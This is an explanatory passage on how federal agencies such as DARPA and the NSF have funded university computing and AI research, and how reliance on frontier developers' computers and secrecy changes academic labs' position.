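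Federal agencies still pay for much of the training of researchers at universities. Between 1985 and 1995, about 56% of graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley received federal money. The federal share of all university research spending fell from 73% in 1968 to 55% in 2024 (Duraisamy, *Research Funding @ US Universities*, 2026). Those figures cover every subject, so computer science may differ. A data analysis by kchoover14, *Federal Funding Dependency Varies Substantially by Research Field at R1 Universities*, found that business funding of university research has been growing in only two fields, computer science and the life sciences.

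Ownership of the best equipment has changed much more. In the 1960s Project MAC gave MIT some of the most advanced computing anywhere, and from 1981 to 1995 the federal government paid for about 65% of the research equipment that computer science departments bought. Today cloud companies and a few developers own the computers that can train a frontier model, and universities have to ask them for access.

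In the 1960s and 1970s, defense money often paid for unusually open research. DARPA held meetings where its contractors debated their results, and in its chip design program of the late 1970s it chose not to classify the work or restrict publication. Several of its current programs also require teams to release their software. Frontier developers publish some research but generally keep the details of training their best models secret for commercial reasons, so a university laboratory can learn much less from them than a computer company could learn from MIT in 1965. The NSA has pressed for even more secrecy in cryptography.

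If DARPA had closed IPTO in 1970, the main AI laboratories would have lost most of their income, and the NSF couldn't have replaced it quickly. Even a partial withdrawal hurt SRI's robotics group. Anthropic, by contrast, lost the Pentagon as a customer in 2026 and kept growing. A university group that relies on one DARPA program is still in much the same position as SRI's group was, and it has fewer alternatives if other agencies also cut funding. *Federal Funding of Academic Research*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that politicians have been considering steep cuts to the NSF. Such cuts would probably harm academic AI far more than the Pentagon could by canceling its agreements with the frontier developers.
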